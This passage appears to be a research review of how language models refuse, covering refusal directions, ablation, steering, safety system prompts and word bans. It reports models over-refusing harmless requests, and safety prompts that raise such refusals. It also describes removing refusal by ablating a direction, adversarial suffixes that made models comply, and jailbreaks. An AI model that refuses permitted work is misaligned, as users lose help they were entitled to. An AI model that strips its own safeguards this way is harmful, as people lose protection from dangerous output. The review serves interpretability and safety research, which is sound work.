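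Another possible explanation for the refusal direction's failure at layer 14 is that the two interventions together may have damaged the text so badly that the model could no longer refuse. In Llama, a safety classifier flagged 98% of the resulting replies as unsafe, but a separate judge found almost no usable harmful information in them, scoring them 0.01 out of 3 on average. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding refusal early may cause a failure of its own.

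The best support for their account comes from adding the refusal direction after the steering. This restored many refusals of harmful requests, while the models still refused none of the 50 harmless questions. The steered models must therefore have kept some information about which requests were harmful, and the added direction helped them use it to refuse them.

None of this shows that a character set by a prompt works the same way, because Zhong and Li did not test their compliant prompts on the harmful requests. Adding a vector directly may also move activations further than a prompt would.

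### How a character prompt could still need the refusal direction

If a prompt sets a character that changes refusals, it could act upstream of the refusal direction, r̂, by changing how strongly the model represents a request as suspicious. For example, a cautious character might raise a borderline request's component along r̂ from 1 to 2, crossing the refusal threshold of 1.5. The prompt's effect and trained refusal would then start in different parts of the network but both act through r̂, so ablating r̂ would disable both.

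A prompt could also depend on r̂ without changing the component along it. This is what happens if character acts as a gate, as Zhong and Li propose. In the simplest version, later layers multiply the component along r̂ by a number g that depends on the model's character:

refusal score = g × r̂ᵀx

| Request and character | Component along r̂ | g | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, default character | 3 | 1 | 3 (refuses) |
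| Harmful, compliant character | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 (complies) |
| Harmful, compliant character, component doubled before the gate | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 (complies) |
| Borderline, default character | 1 | 1 | 1 (complies) |
| Borderline, cautious character | 1 | 2 | 2 (refuses) |
| Borderline, cautious character, r̂ ablated | 0 | 2 | 0 (complies) |

The cautious character causes a refusal here even though it leaves the component along r̂ at 1. Its shift could be at right angles to r̂, in which case a mediation experiment that held the component at the value it has without the prompt would show no effect passing through r̂. Ablating r̂ would still disable the prompt, because the gate would be multiplying zero. If the prompt acted upstream of r̂ instead, holding the component fixed would remove the prompt's effect. Running both experiments would distinguish the two arrangements.

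Unlike an upstream effect, a gate of this kind can't make the model refuse a harmless request with a component of −1, whatever positive value g takes. A cautious character that worked through such a gate could increase refusals only of requests that already raise some suspicion. An order to refuse everything must work differently, since it makes models refuse even a question about primary colours.

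### How much system prompts change refusals

A system prompt can share a mechanism with trained refusal only if it affects refusals. Two studies of the open model Qwen3 8B give different impressions of how large this effect is.

Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, studied harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. They gave the model four system prompts, ranging from one that put helpfulness above safety to one consisting of the paper's title. The refusal rate varied substantially with the prompt, and the model refused more of these harmless requests when the prompt emphasised safety.

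They also tested a system prompt that other researchers had written to reduce mistaken refusals. The table gives average refusal rates over three sets of harmless requests and three sets of harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless refused, no prompt | Harmless refused, prompt | Harmful refused, no prompt | Harmful refused, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6% | 46.4% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.2% | 39.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
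| Qwen3 8B | 14.8% | 22.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

The prompt had the opposite of its intended effect in Llama and Qwen. The change was largest on the ORBench benchmark, where refusals rose from 67% to 93% in Llama and from 31% to 54% in Qwen. Refusals of harmful requests stayed about the same, but they were already close to 100%.

Qi and colleagues also measured how the order "Please refuse to answer me!" changed the model's probabilities for the next word. Subtracting this change at the start of each reply lowered Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 32.6% to 10.0%, and adding it raised them to 56.6%. An order to refuse and trained refusal therefore make much the same words more likely. This is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, since some overlap is almost inevitable so close to the output.

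Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a much weaker effect while training models to explain their own behaviour. They had another model write system prompts that described the user's role, such as an assistant in a children's homework programme or a sex-education teacher for adults, to push Qwen3 8B toward refusing or complying. They paired these prompts with harmful requests and with harmless ones that models often refuse by mistake. They report that a prompt almost never turned a reply into a refusal, which they attribute to safety training making refusals stable across system prompts.

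It is not entirely clear which change was rare, because the labels in the experiment describe how the reply would change if the prompt were removed. A "change to refusal" could mean that the model answered with the role description and refused without it. If so, the rare event was that a role led the model to answer rather than refuse.

The different impressions most likely come from what the prompts contained. Qi and colleagues instructed the model how to treat requests, whereas Guo and colleagues gave it a fact about the user. The large effect on gpt-oss-20b also came from an instruction, in that case to consider potential harm. Instructions may influence refusal more than descriptions of the user do. The choice of requests may matter too, since a role can't cause a refusal if the model would have refused anyway.

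If system prompts worked mainly by changing the model's estimate of harm, a description of the user should often matter, because the same answer can be suitable for a teacher and unsuitable for a child. The stability that Guo and colleagues report fits better with Zheng and colleagues' finding that safety prompts make models more likely to refuse in general. Both studies used models with the refusal direction intact, so neither shows whether prompts work without it.

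The older Qwen models hardly responded to a safety prompt after ablation, perhaps because they respond weakly to system prompts in general. The results for Qwen3 8B show that not all Qwen models do. Qwen3 8B would be a good model for repeating the ablation test with borderline harmless requests, because a system prompt changes how often the intact model refuses them.

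## Refusals for different reasons and the directions behind them

Asking whether safety prompts act through "the" refusal direction assumes that a model has only one. Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusals of harmful requests, but models also decline requests that are too vague, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. If those refusals use other directions, a refusal caused by a safety prompt might use yet another.

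### Directions for eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 sets of requests that a model should decline. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice the model isn't qualified to give. Two concern abilities the model lacks, two contain incomplete or ambiguous requests, and the last comes from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look unsafe. For each set, the researchers computed a direction as the difference in means between 32 of these requests and 32 benign ones. The table gives some cosines between these directions in Gemma 2 9B.

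| | General safety | Crime | Professional advice | Treats model as human | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Crime | 0.73 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Treats model as human | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Incomplete | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 1 |

Directions estimated from different samples of the same category had average cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise can't explain the low values. Differences in topic don't seem to explain them either, because every category covers many topics. The safety directions mostly resemble one another, and so do the directions for vague and unanswerable requests.

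The moderate cosines are weaker evidence of a shared component than they look, because ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of benign requests. If the averages for two refused sets and the benign set are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. Both directions start at the benign average, so the angle between them is 60° and their cosine is 0.5, even if the two refused sets share nothing except being unlike the benign set. Only cosines well above 0.5, such as the 0.80 between crime and professional advice, suggest that the refused sets have something more in common.

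### The same behaviour with different stated reasons

The researchers then added each direction while the model answered 200 test prompts, half harmful and half benign. In Gemma, all 11 directions led to the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones.

| Steering strength in Gemma | Harmful refused, safety directions and XSTest | Benign refused, safety directions and XSTest | Harmful refused, other directions | Benign refused, other directions |
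|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 95–99% | 56–82% | 91–96% | 38–40% |
| Strong | 99–100% | 96–100% | 94–100% | 47–71% |
| Very strong | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 88–97% |

The last row reveals little about the trade-off, because a model that refuses everything also refuses every benign request. The other rows are better evidence. With the crime direction added at moderate strength, the model refused 98% of harmful requests and 66% of benign ones. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, added more strongly, it refused 100% and 66%. The two directions therefore led to nearly the same refusal rates, but at different strengths. However, the model refused at least 89% of harmful requests even at the weakest strength tested, which leaves little room for the directions to differ.

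Steering with different directions changed the reason the model gave for refusing. When the researchers steered Gemma on 25 harmful requests with the general safety direction, it cited safety or ethics in every refusal. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, it cited its own limits in every refusal. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. The effect was weaker in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, which more often cited safety when steered with this same direction.

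Another experiment kept the topic fixed. The researchers rewrote safety requests to invite refusals based on the limits of the model's abilities, then computed a new direction from them. Steering with this direction raised the number of refusals citing those limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. When they instead rewrote safety requests to be vague, steering didn't increase the number of refusals citing vagueness, which went from 14 to 11. A direction can therefore carry information about the reason for a refusal, but it doesn't always determine which reason the model gives.

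### What remains after each direction is removed

The researchers also ablated each direction and tested the model on a mixed pool of requests that it normally refused. The table gives the percentage of these refusals that ablation removed.

| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen 7B, safety refusals | Qwen 7B, other refusals | Gemma 2 9B, safety refusals | Gemma 2 9B, other refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
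| General safety | 8% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Crime | 57% | 30% | 18% | 5% |
| Treats model as human | 0% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Another selection of general safety requests | 92% | 76% | 96% | 25% |
| Mixture of all 11 sets, average of five samples | 37% | 31% | 57% | 16% |

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* treats the poor results of directions from single categories as evidence that refusal has several components. But most of these directions also failed on refusals in their own category. Ablating the general safety direction removed only 3% of Gemma's safety refusals, so its failure on other refusals doesn't show that those use a separate mechanism. A direction from another selection of requests in the same dataset removed 96%, so the choice of requests can evidently matter more than their category.

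The paper also reports in its main results that a direction built from all 11 sets removed 87% of refusals in Qwen and 81% in Gemma. In its appendix, however, the 87% comes from the other selection of general safety requests, and the 81% comes from the best of five directions from a filtered mixture. Directions from unfiltered mixtures removed an average of 35% of refusals in Qwen and 46% in Gemma.

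The gap between columns is therefore the best evidence that refusal has several components. In Gemma, the other selection removed nearly all safety refusals but only a quarter of the rest. However, refusals don't always divide into safety and everything else. After the researchers ablated a safety-derived direction in Llama 3 8B, the model still refused 43% of one set of safety requests, about the same share as in some sets unrelated to safety.

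None of the 11 sets contains refusals ordered by a prompt. The nearest case is an extra direction that the researchers estimated while a template in the user's message forced the model to answer with either "comply" or a fixed refusal sentence. Ablating this direction removed 45% of ordinary refusals in Qwen 1.8B and 19% in Gemma, where it removed more than any of the 11 category directions. However, the direction came from a contrast between harmful and benign requests, and the refusals in the test didn't depend on the template, so the result doesn't show whether ablation would remove a refusal that depends on an order.

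### Shared and specific features

To look for common parts inside the directions, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of vectors from a large learned dictionary. Leaving out a constant term, the sum is:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, and each zⱼ, called a latent, is zero for most inputs. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few latents, which is meant to make each latent correspond to a recognisable feature, such as a request for a drawing.

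The researchers ranked the latents by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on benign ones. A latent active on 28 of 32 refused requests and 4 of 32 benign ones would score 0.75. For each category, they averaged the directions of the ten highest-ranked latents. Adding the resulting vector also made Gemma refuse both harmful and benign requests.

The paper then compares longer lists, taking the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents for each of the 11 sets. At a middle layer, 893 latents were on every list. Two random lists of this length would share about 61. The paper concludes that refusals share a core of features, while a smaller number of other features reflect particular subjects and styles.

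The shared core may be smaller than 893, because few latents are active for any one token. A latent that is never active on either kind of request scores 0. If fewer than 1,000 latents scored above zero, latents like these would fill the remaining places on each list, and a fixed tie-breaking rule would put the same ones on every list. The benign requests were also mostly the same, which makes the lists more alike.

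The latents are also hard to interpret. The researchers had GPT-4 label them from the prompts that activated them most. GPT-4 labeled one latent as missing or external content when it saw examples from all the data, but as malware and exposing personal information when it saw only requests about crime. So a feature shared by two kinds of refusal may have a different role in each, or no role that a short label can describe.

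### Refusing for lack of knowledge and for safety

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* gives each kind of refusal its own control, which avoids the problem of a shared benign set. It uses 213 groups of four prompts, with the topic and wording as similar as possible within each group. In one group, the user asks for the phone number of a fictional character (which doesn't exist), a named neighbour (which is private), the Library of Congress, or the management office of the user's building. A model should refuse the first two requests and answer the last two.

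The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each that they had fine-tuned to give both kinds of refusal. At every layer, they computed the average shift from the knowledge controls to the knowledge refusals, and the average shift from the safety controls to the safety refusals. At the layer where the two shifts were most alike, their cosine ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across the models. These values are better evidence of a shared component than the cosines from the 11 sets, and they are well above the chance levels that Reblitz-Richardson found at the same token in three other models.

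The researchers then split each shift into a common part, along the line midway between the two shifts, and a specific part at right angles to it. The common part had a length of 0.92–0.95 and the specific part 0.32–0.39. These figures follow directly from the cosine c:

common = √((1 + c) / 2)

specific = √((1 − c) / 2)

If two shifts of unit length have a cosine of 0.75, their common part (their average) has length 0.94, and the part that separates them (half their difference) has length 0.35. Even two perpendicular shifts would have a common part of length 0.71, so a length above 0.9 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

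A classifier trained to distinguish safety refusals from their controls also classified 80–86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but one trained on the knowledge prompts classified only 58–63% of the safety prompts correctly (chance is 50%). The second classifier may rely mostly on signs that the thing asked about doesn't exist, which don't help it recognise private information.

The paper describes refusal as a "commit-then-specify" process, in which a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing and later layers specify the reason. In the final layer, the common direction makes words such as "sorry" more likely and words such as "sure" less likely. The difference between the two shifts separates words about available information from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". A direction specific to knowledge refusals stays almost inactive until the last few layers.

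Adding either full shift generally made models refuse more of the control requests, strongly in the fine-tuned Llama and weakly in the fine-tuned Gemma. Adding only the specific part of each shift changed the stated reason for refusing. The knowledge part led to explanations about missing information, and the safety part to explanations about harm or policy. The paper illustrates this with a single matched pair, but the counts from the 11 sets show the same pattern.

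It is less certain whether the refusal or the reason comes first. A model needs some information about what is wrong with a request before it can refuse, and the lopsided overlap is already present in early layers. The researchers also changed Gemma's reasons by adding the 11 directions at a layer about halfway through the network, so the last layers may only put into words a reason that the model already represents. Any system prompt was the same for all four prompts in a group, so the experiment includes no refusals caused by a system prompt.

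### Cones of refusal directions and a single control

Wollschläger and colleagues argue that refusal has no single direction, even for harmful requests alone. They found directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They adjusted a vector until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests but barely changed its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

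They extended the search to a cone, which is the set of all combinations of some perpendicular vectors b₁, …, bₙ with weights that are not negative:

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where every λ ≥ 0 and at least one is positive

With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. Every vector in a refusal cone should control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. But as they added dimensions, more of the vectors they sampled had weak effects, especially in smaller models.

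Someone who believes in a single mechanism has a good reply: many vectors may feed one control. Suppose later layers add two coordinates, and the model refuses if the sum is above 2.5. A harmful request gives (2, 2), so its score is 4. Ablating a unit vector (a, b) from the cone lowers the score by:

2(a + b)²

Since a² + b² = 1 and neither number is negative, (a + b)² lies between 1 and 2. The score therefore falls by at least 2, to 2 or less, and the model complies. Adding any vector from the cone raises the score. Every vector in this two-dimensional cone therefore passes both tests, even though refusal depends on a single number.

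The same example shows why perpendicular vectors need not be independent mechanisms. If r̂ and v̂ are perpendicular, ablating v̂ leaves the component along r̂ unchanged at that layer:

r̂ᵀ(x − v̂v̂ᵀx) = r̂ᵀx

But a later layer can still combine the two components, as this one does by adding them, or read the component along v̂ and write the result along r̂.

Representational independence rules out this second kind of interaction but not the first. Using that standard, Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions, each generally less effective than the one before. Ablating four or more of these together in Gemma 2 2B removed more refusals than ablating the difference in means, while ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not. The independent directions therefore seem to carry different information. A single control could still produce this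 result. In the example, ablating one coordinate lowers the score to 2, and ablating both lowers it to 0.

The search may have favoured directions that act through the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues trained each new vector on replies generated while the difference-in-means direction was ablated or added, so the vectors were optimised to reproduce that direction's effects. They acknowledge that using the same target replies for every direction may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

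They also checked whether text could affect one of the independent directions, since optimisation can find vectors that a model never normally uses. They trained adversarial suffixes to lower the activation's alignment with the direction and to make the model comply. The suffixes lowered the alignment, and 36% of the attacks succeeded. Text can evidently affect this direction, although the suffixes may have worked partly in other ways.

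If a single control governed refusal in a model, some direction would remove every kind of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the best direction in the study of 11 sets removed 97% of safety refusals but only 41% of other refusals. Either Gemma has more than one control, or nobody has yet found the right direction.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The difference between harmfulness and refusal is clearer than the difference between kinds of refusal. Zhao and colleagues located harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the end of the template. They noticed that the template mattered when they removed the tokens that normally follow a request, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81% in Qwen 2 7B. The model may finish computing whether to refuse at those tokens, but removing them also gives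 it an unfamiliar format, which could itself explain the drop.

To locate each kind of information, they scored an activation h by which of two averages it resembled more:

s(h) = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, answered harmless)

A positive score means the activation is closer to those of refused harmful requests. For harmful requests that the model answered, the score at the end of the template turned negative in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen 2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

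Zhao and colleagues also report that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without making the model represent the request as harmless. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on how they represented harm. These results add to the evidence that a model can lose its trained refusal but still keep the information a safety prompt relies on.

The harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did. This fits the idea that several representations of harm activate a single refusal mechanism.

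Evidence from Gemma 2 9B makes even the refusal part look less uniform. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* includes two contrasts that hold harm roughly fixed:

A = mean(refused harmful) − mean(answered harmful)

B = mean(refused harmless) − mean(answered harmless)

The cosine between A and B was about 0.28. If deciding to refuse always added the same vector, A and B would both equal that vector and their cosine would be 1. Noise explains only part of the difference, because repeated estimates of A had an average cosine of 0.86 with one another, and repeated estimates of B had 0.77. The cosine between B and the usual contrast between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones was about 0.10.

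Differences in wording may explain some of this, because harmless requests that a model refuses often contain alarming words, and harmful ones that it answers may be subtle. The result doesn't directly contradict Zhao and colleagues' scores, since an activation can be closer to one average than to another and still differ from the closer one in many ways. But in this model, at least, the difference in means on harmful requests is a poor guide to what happens when the model refuses a harmless one.

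### What the accounts predict for a refusal ordered by a prompt

If many inputs feed into a single refusal mechanism, a refusal instructed by the prompt can survive ablation of the usual refusal direction. Suppose harmful requests produce the activation (3, 0), harmless ones produce (−1, 0), and an instruction to refuse adds (0, 4). The model refuses when the sum of the coordinates is above 2.5. The normalized difference in means between harmful and harmless requests is r̂ = (1, 0).

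| Request | Intact | r̂ ablated | Direction of the sum, (1, 1)/√2, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no order | 3 (refuses) | 0 (complies) | 0 (complies) |
| Harmful, order | 7 (refuses) | 4 (refuses) | 0 (complies) |
| Harmless, order | 3 (refuses) | 4 (refuses) | 0 (complies) |

Ablating r̂ stops only the trained refusals, while ablating the direction along which the control receives both inputs also stops refusals caused by the safety prompt. The safety prompt that kept working in the ablated Llama 2 models is therefore compatible with a single control, because the ablation may have removed only one of the control's inputs.

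The other accounts make different predictions.

| Account | Alignment of an ordered refusal with trained refusal | Result that would support the account |
|---|---|---|
| One control with many inputs | Possibly none until the inputs combine | Ablating one later direction stops both kinds of refusal |
| Shared commitment, then a reason | High in the middle layers, lower in the last ones | Adding the part specific to ordered refusals makes the model cite its instructions |
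| Several independent mechanisms | No particular alignment | Different ablations stop different refusals, and no single direction stops them all |
| Harm first, then refusal | Depends on whether the prompt requires a judgment about harm | Removing the representation of harm stops a safety prompt but not an order to refuse everything |

If the last account is right, where a safety prompt acts should depend on what it changes. The system prompt comes before the user's request, so it can influence activations at the end of both the request and the template. A prompt that changes what the model treats as harmful should shift activations along the harmfulness direction at the end of the request. If the prompt only makes the model more likely to refuse, activations should instead shift along the refusal direction at the end of the template. Zheng and colleagues found that safety prompts increase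 false refusals, which favours the second possibility, but they measured activations only at the last input token, where a change in refusal would appear in either case.

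## Prompt rules that forbid harmless content

Many prompt rules have nothing to do with harm. An airline may tell its chatbot not to discuss competitors, and a programmer may tell a coding assistant not to edit a certain folder. If safety prompts kept working in the ablated Llama 2 models because those models still followed ordinary instructions, the models should also follow rules like these. They would break the rules if obeying prohibitions in general depended on the refusal direction.

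### Leaving something out and declining to answer

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and a rule forbids the word "Paris". The model could decline to answer, describe the city with the Eiffel Tower, or name the wrong city. Only declining is a refusal. In the other two cases, the model obeys the rule while still giving an answer.

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a word so that others can guess it, without using certain related words. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tested whether two open models would obey this rule on 194 Italian Taboo cards. Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words on 34.0% of the cards when it wasn't told what they were and on 91.2% when the prompt told it to avoid them, so the rule prevented about 87% of the violations. Gpt-oss-20b obeyed the rule on 97.4% of the cards when it reasoned first and on 72.2% when it did not.

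Adding the refusal direction made the models that Arditi and colleagues tested decline harmless requests, whereas a model obeying a word ban still answers, but without the banned word. This suggests that the direction does not control omission, although adding a large vector could hide a subtler effect.

Some rules require a chatbot to leave something out of one reply and refuse another request entirely. An airline's chatbot that must not discuss competitors can plan a trip to Rome without mentioning them. If a customer asks it to compare the airline's fares with a rival's, it can give only the airline's own. *WildGuard* (2024), a tool for classifying replies, would count this as a "selective refusal" if the chatbot refuses the other part. If the customer wants only a rival's timetable, the chatbot has to decline. Following the rule may therefore require the refusal direction for some requests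 but not others. Even when the chatbot declines, it does so because of company policy, not harm, and refusal directions mainly track the reason for refusing, according to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*.

The wording of a refusal can help show whether it came from the prompt or from training. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) tests models with a system instruction to answer harmful requests with "I cannot answer", and scores replies in those exact words separately from refusals in general. A model that consistently uses the dictated words is probably following the instruction, whereas "I am sorry, I refuse" could come from training alone. But a model could refuse through the refusal direction and take only its wording from the prompt.

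### The components that suppress a forbidden answer

*Forbidden Facts* (2023) is an early attempt to find the parts of a model that enforce a word ban. The researchers told Llama 2 chat models to complete a factual statement truthfully but forbade the correct answer. The models often gave a wrong answer instead.

The 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and an MLP. With the initial representation of the input, that makes 1,057 components. *Forbidden Facts* ranks these by how much each helps to suppress the correct answer, and finds that the top 35 or so (28 heads and seven MLPs) are enough to reproduce the full suppression. A workshop abstract of the paper gives 41. The number barely changes with model size, at 36 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 34 in the 70-billion-parameter one.

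These are only about 3% of the smallest model's components, but they worked in varied ways, and many relied on faulty heuristics. In one example, adding "from California" to a prompt led the smallest model to wrongly answer "Bay".

The researchers did not test the refusal direction. The variety of the components doesn't settle whether a word ban depends on it, because many different heads can write to one direction. A stronger argument comes from what a word ban has to do. If we ignore the final normalisation step, adding c times the refusal direction r̂ to the last activation changes the score of a word w by:

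Δ score(w) = c × u_wᵀr̂

Here u_w is the fixed vector the model uses to score w. Since r̂ is fixed too, adding it shifts the relative scores of words the same way in every prompt. It can't lower the score of "Paris" most in one prompt and "Rome" most in another, so something else must encode which word is forbidden.

The refusal direction r̂ could still signal that some prohibition is in force, while other components apply the prohibition to the right word. Ablating r̂ would then disable every word ban, even though r̂ contains no information about particular words.

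### When word bans fail

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied word bans in a newer model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The experiment used 2,500 prompts that each had one natural single-word answer, such as "Paris". Rana measured P₀, the probability that the model would give this answer without a ban, then banned the word and sampled 16 answers per prompt. The following formula describes how the probability of a violation rose with P₀:

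p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀)

where σ is the same function as in DRO's loss. The formula gives 5% when P₀ is 0, 17% when it is 0.5 and 45% when it is 1. Individual prompts varied widely around these values.

Rana compared cases in which the ban worked with cases in which it failed to find where it took effect. For prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the two groups looked almost the same inside the network without the ban, but diverged in the last six of the 28 layers when it was added. The table shows how much the two parts of the final layer added to the forbidden word's score.

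| Outcome of the ban | Attention | MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked | −1.2 | +9.7 | +8.5 |
| Failed | −0.8 | +12.4 | +11.6 |

Attention made the forbidden word less likely whether or not the ban worked. Most of the difference between successful and failed bans came from the MLP, which promoted the natural answer less when the ban worked.

Rana also ran the model with the ban but replaced the activation at the token just before the answer with the one from a run without the ban. When the ban had worked, replacing the activation after the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 on average. Replacing it after any of the first 18 layers had almost no effect.

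At this token, the ban acts mostly in or near the top fifth of the network, which Arditi and colleagues excluded when they chose refusal directions. This is weak evidence that word bans and trained refusals use separate mechanisms. Earlier layers may process the ban at other tokens, where the late layers can read the result, and any ban on a particular word must eventually change that word's score. The late layers might also need a signal along r̂ from earlier in the network. Rana reran all the experiments after correcting errors in a first version, but they cover only one model and one-word answers.

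Naming a forbidden word can also make a model more likely to output it. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model used the word anyway, compared with 13% of the cases where it didn't.

### Vectors for instructions

Mentioning a word causes a similar problem for researchers who try to represent a ban as a vector. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, paired requests that differed only in whether they included an instruction, such as to answer in JSON, a data format. They computed the average shift that the instruction caused at the last input token, in the same way as for a safety prompt, and scaled it to length one to get a vector u. To steer the model without the written instruction, they added u with a strength of:

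c = z̄ − uᵀx′

where x′ is the new request's activation and z̄ is the average component along u when the instruction is present. If z̄ is 6 and the new request has a component of 2, they add 4u. Across four small models, steering raised obedience to unstated format instructions from about 10% to about 30%.

For instructions to avoid a word, the method produced vectors that made the word more likely, so Stolfo and colleagues instead computed a vector for including the word and subtracted it. This made the word appear less often, whether or not the prompt also banned it. For example, a model asked to give the steps in a software task without using the word "step" still wrote "By following these steps". With steering, it gave the instructions without the word and called them a "comprehensive guide".

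A three-dimensional example shows why subtracting the inclusion vector can work even if the written ban uses a different mechanism. The first coordinate represents that the prompt mentions "step", the second that the model should include the word, and the third that the model should avoid the word. Suppose the first two make the word more likely.

| Text added to the request | Shift in the activation |
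|---|---|
| A mention of "step" with no rule | (4, 0, 0) |
| "Include the word step" | (4, 2, 0) |
| "Do not use the word step" | (4, 0, 2) |

The vector for the ban mostly represents the mention of the word, so adding it can make the model more likely to use the word. Subtracting the inclusion vector lowers the first two coordinates but doesn't change the third, which represents the ban. Steering can therefore suppress a word without using the model's representation of the ban.

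Candussio and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 4B away from internal features associated with each forbidden word, without stating the rule. The model avoided the words on 55.7% of the cards, far fewer than when the prompt stated the rule. The written rule may do more than weaken the model's representation of the words, although a better choice of features or layer might have narrowed the gap.

The example also shows how to compare a ban with refusal. If r̂ is (0, 0, 1), its cosine with the ban's vector is only 0.45, because most of that vector comes from mentioning the word. Subtracting the shift caused by the mention leaves (0, 0, 2), whose cosine with r̂ is 1. A fair comparison would therefore contrast prompts that forbid a word with prompts that mention it neutrally, and average over many words.

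A search found no paper that makes this comparison. Some later steering research did not test bans. For example, *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) covers instructions about format, capital letters, language, length and including words, but not instructions to leave words out.

A single vector may also fail to capture much of how an instruction works. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) recorded activations at the last token of an instruction in OLMo-2 models and inserted them into runs that contained only the question. Inserting activations from two layers together improved the right answer's ranking by more than the sum of the improvements from inserting each layer's activations alone.

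Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that these activations select which later pathways the model uses to answer. Their tasks asked the model to do something, such as give an adjective's antonym, so prohibitions may work differently. If prohibitions do work this way, a low cosine with r̂ at one layer would not show that they are separate from refusal.

### Instruction-following after refusal removal

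Models mostly still follow general instructions after their refusals are removed. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared ten models with edited versions of them. Across the 42 main edited versions, no score on the IFEval benchmark changed by more than 8 percentage points. Many of these versions still refused often, but some refused fewer than 5% of harmful requests. A separate control edit lowered one model's score by 10.4 points. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) lists a version of Qwen 2.5 72B with its refusals removed among the 50 best open models on IFEval, at 83.4%.

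These scores make it unlikely that models need the refusal direction to follow instructions in general, but they are weaker evidence about prohibitions. IFEval combines prohibitions, such as avoiding a word or using no commas, with positive instructions about format and length. If prohibitions made up a tenth of the score and obedience to them fell from 90% to 50%, the total would drop by only 4 points. A search found no study that separately reports obedience to word bans or topic restrictions after ablation.

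A simple experiment would fill this gap by repeating the four-way comparison with harmless rules in place of safety prompts. These would include bans that the model can obey by leaving something out, bans that require it to decline, and positive instructions such as "mention our loyalty scheme". The table shows whether each kind of rule would still work after ablation.

| What the refusal direction does | Bans obeyed by omission | Bans that require declining | Positive instructions |
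|---|---|---|---|
| Supports only refusals of harmful requests | Works | Works | Works |
| Supports declining for any reason | Works | Fails | Works |
| Supports every prohibition | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Supports instruction-following in general | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Unlike safety prompts in well-trained models, these rules have a large effect that is measurable before ablation. On the Taboo cards, Gemma 3 4B's answers complied with the rule 34.0% of the time by chance when the prompt omitted it, and 91.2% when the prompt included it. Assuming ablation does not change the rate without the rule, the rate with the rule would stay near 91% if the rule did not need the refusal direction, and fall to about 34% if it depended on that direction completely.

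The experiment would need controls for side effects, including the removal of a random direction. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* found that removing refusal changed how much models from two families wrote to justify their decisions. Longer replies have more chances to include a forbidden word, so a length limit like the Taboo study's 30 words would reduce this problem. Researchers should also test reasoning models with and without reasoning. Gpt-oss-20b obeyed the Taboo rule much more often when it reasoned, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that ablation generally lowered scores on reasoning tests. Ablation could therefore make a model break the rule by weakening its reasoning, even if the rule doesn't act through the refusal direction.

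## Whether a shared pathway is a single point of failure

Nobody has yet shown how far safety prompts and trained refusals share a pathway. Even if they do share one, a developer who uses both doesn't necessarily have only one safeguard, because two safeguards can be independent in one way and not in another.

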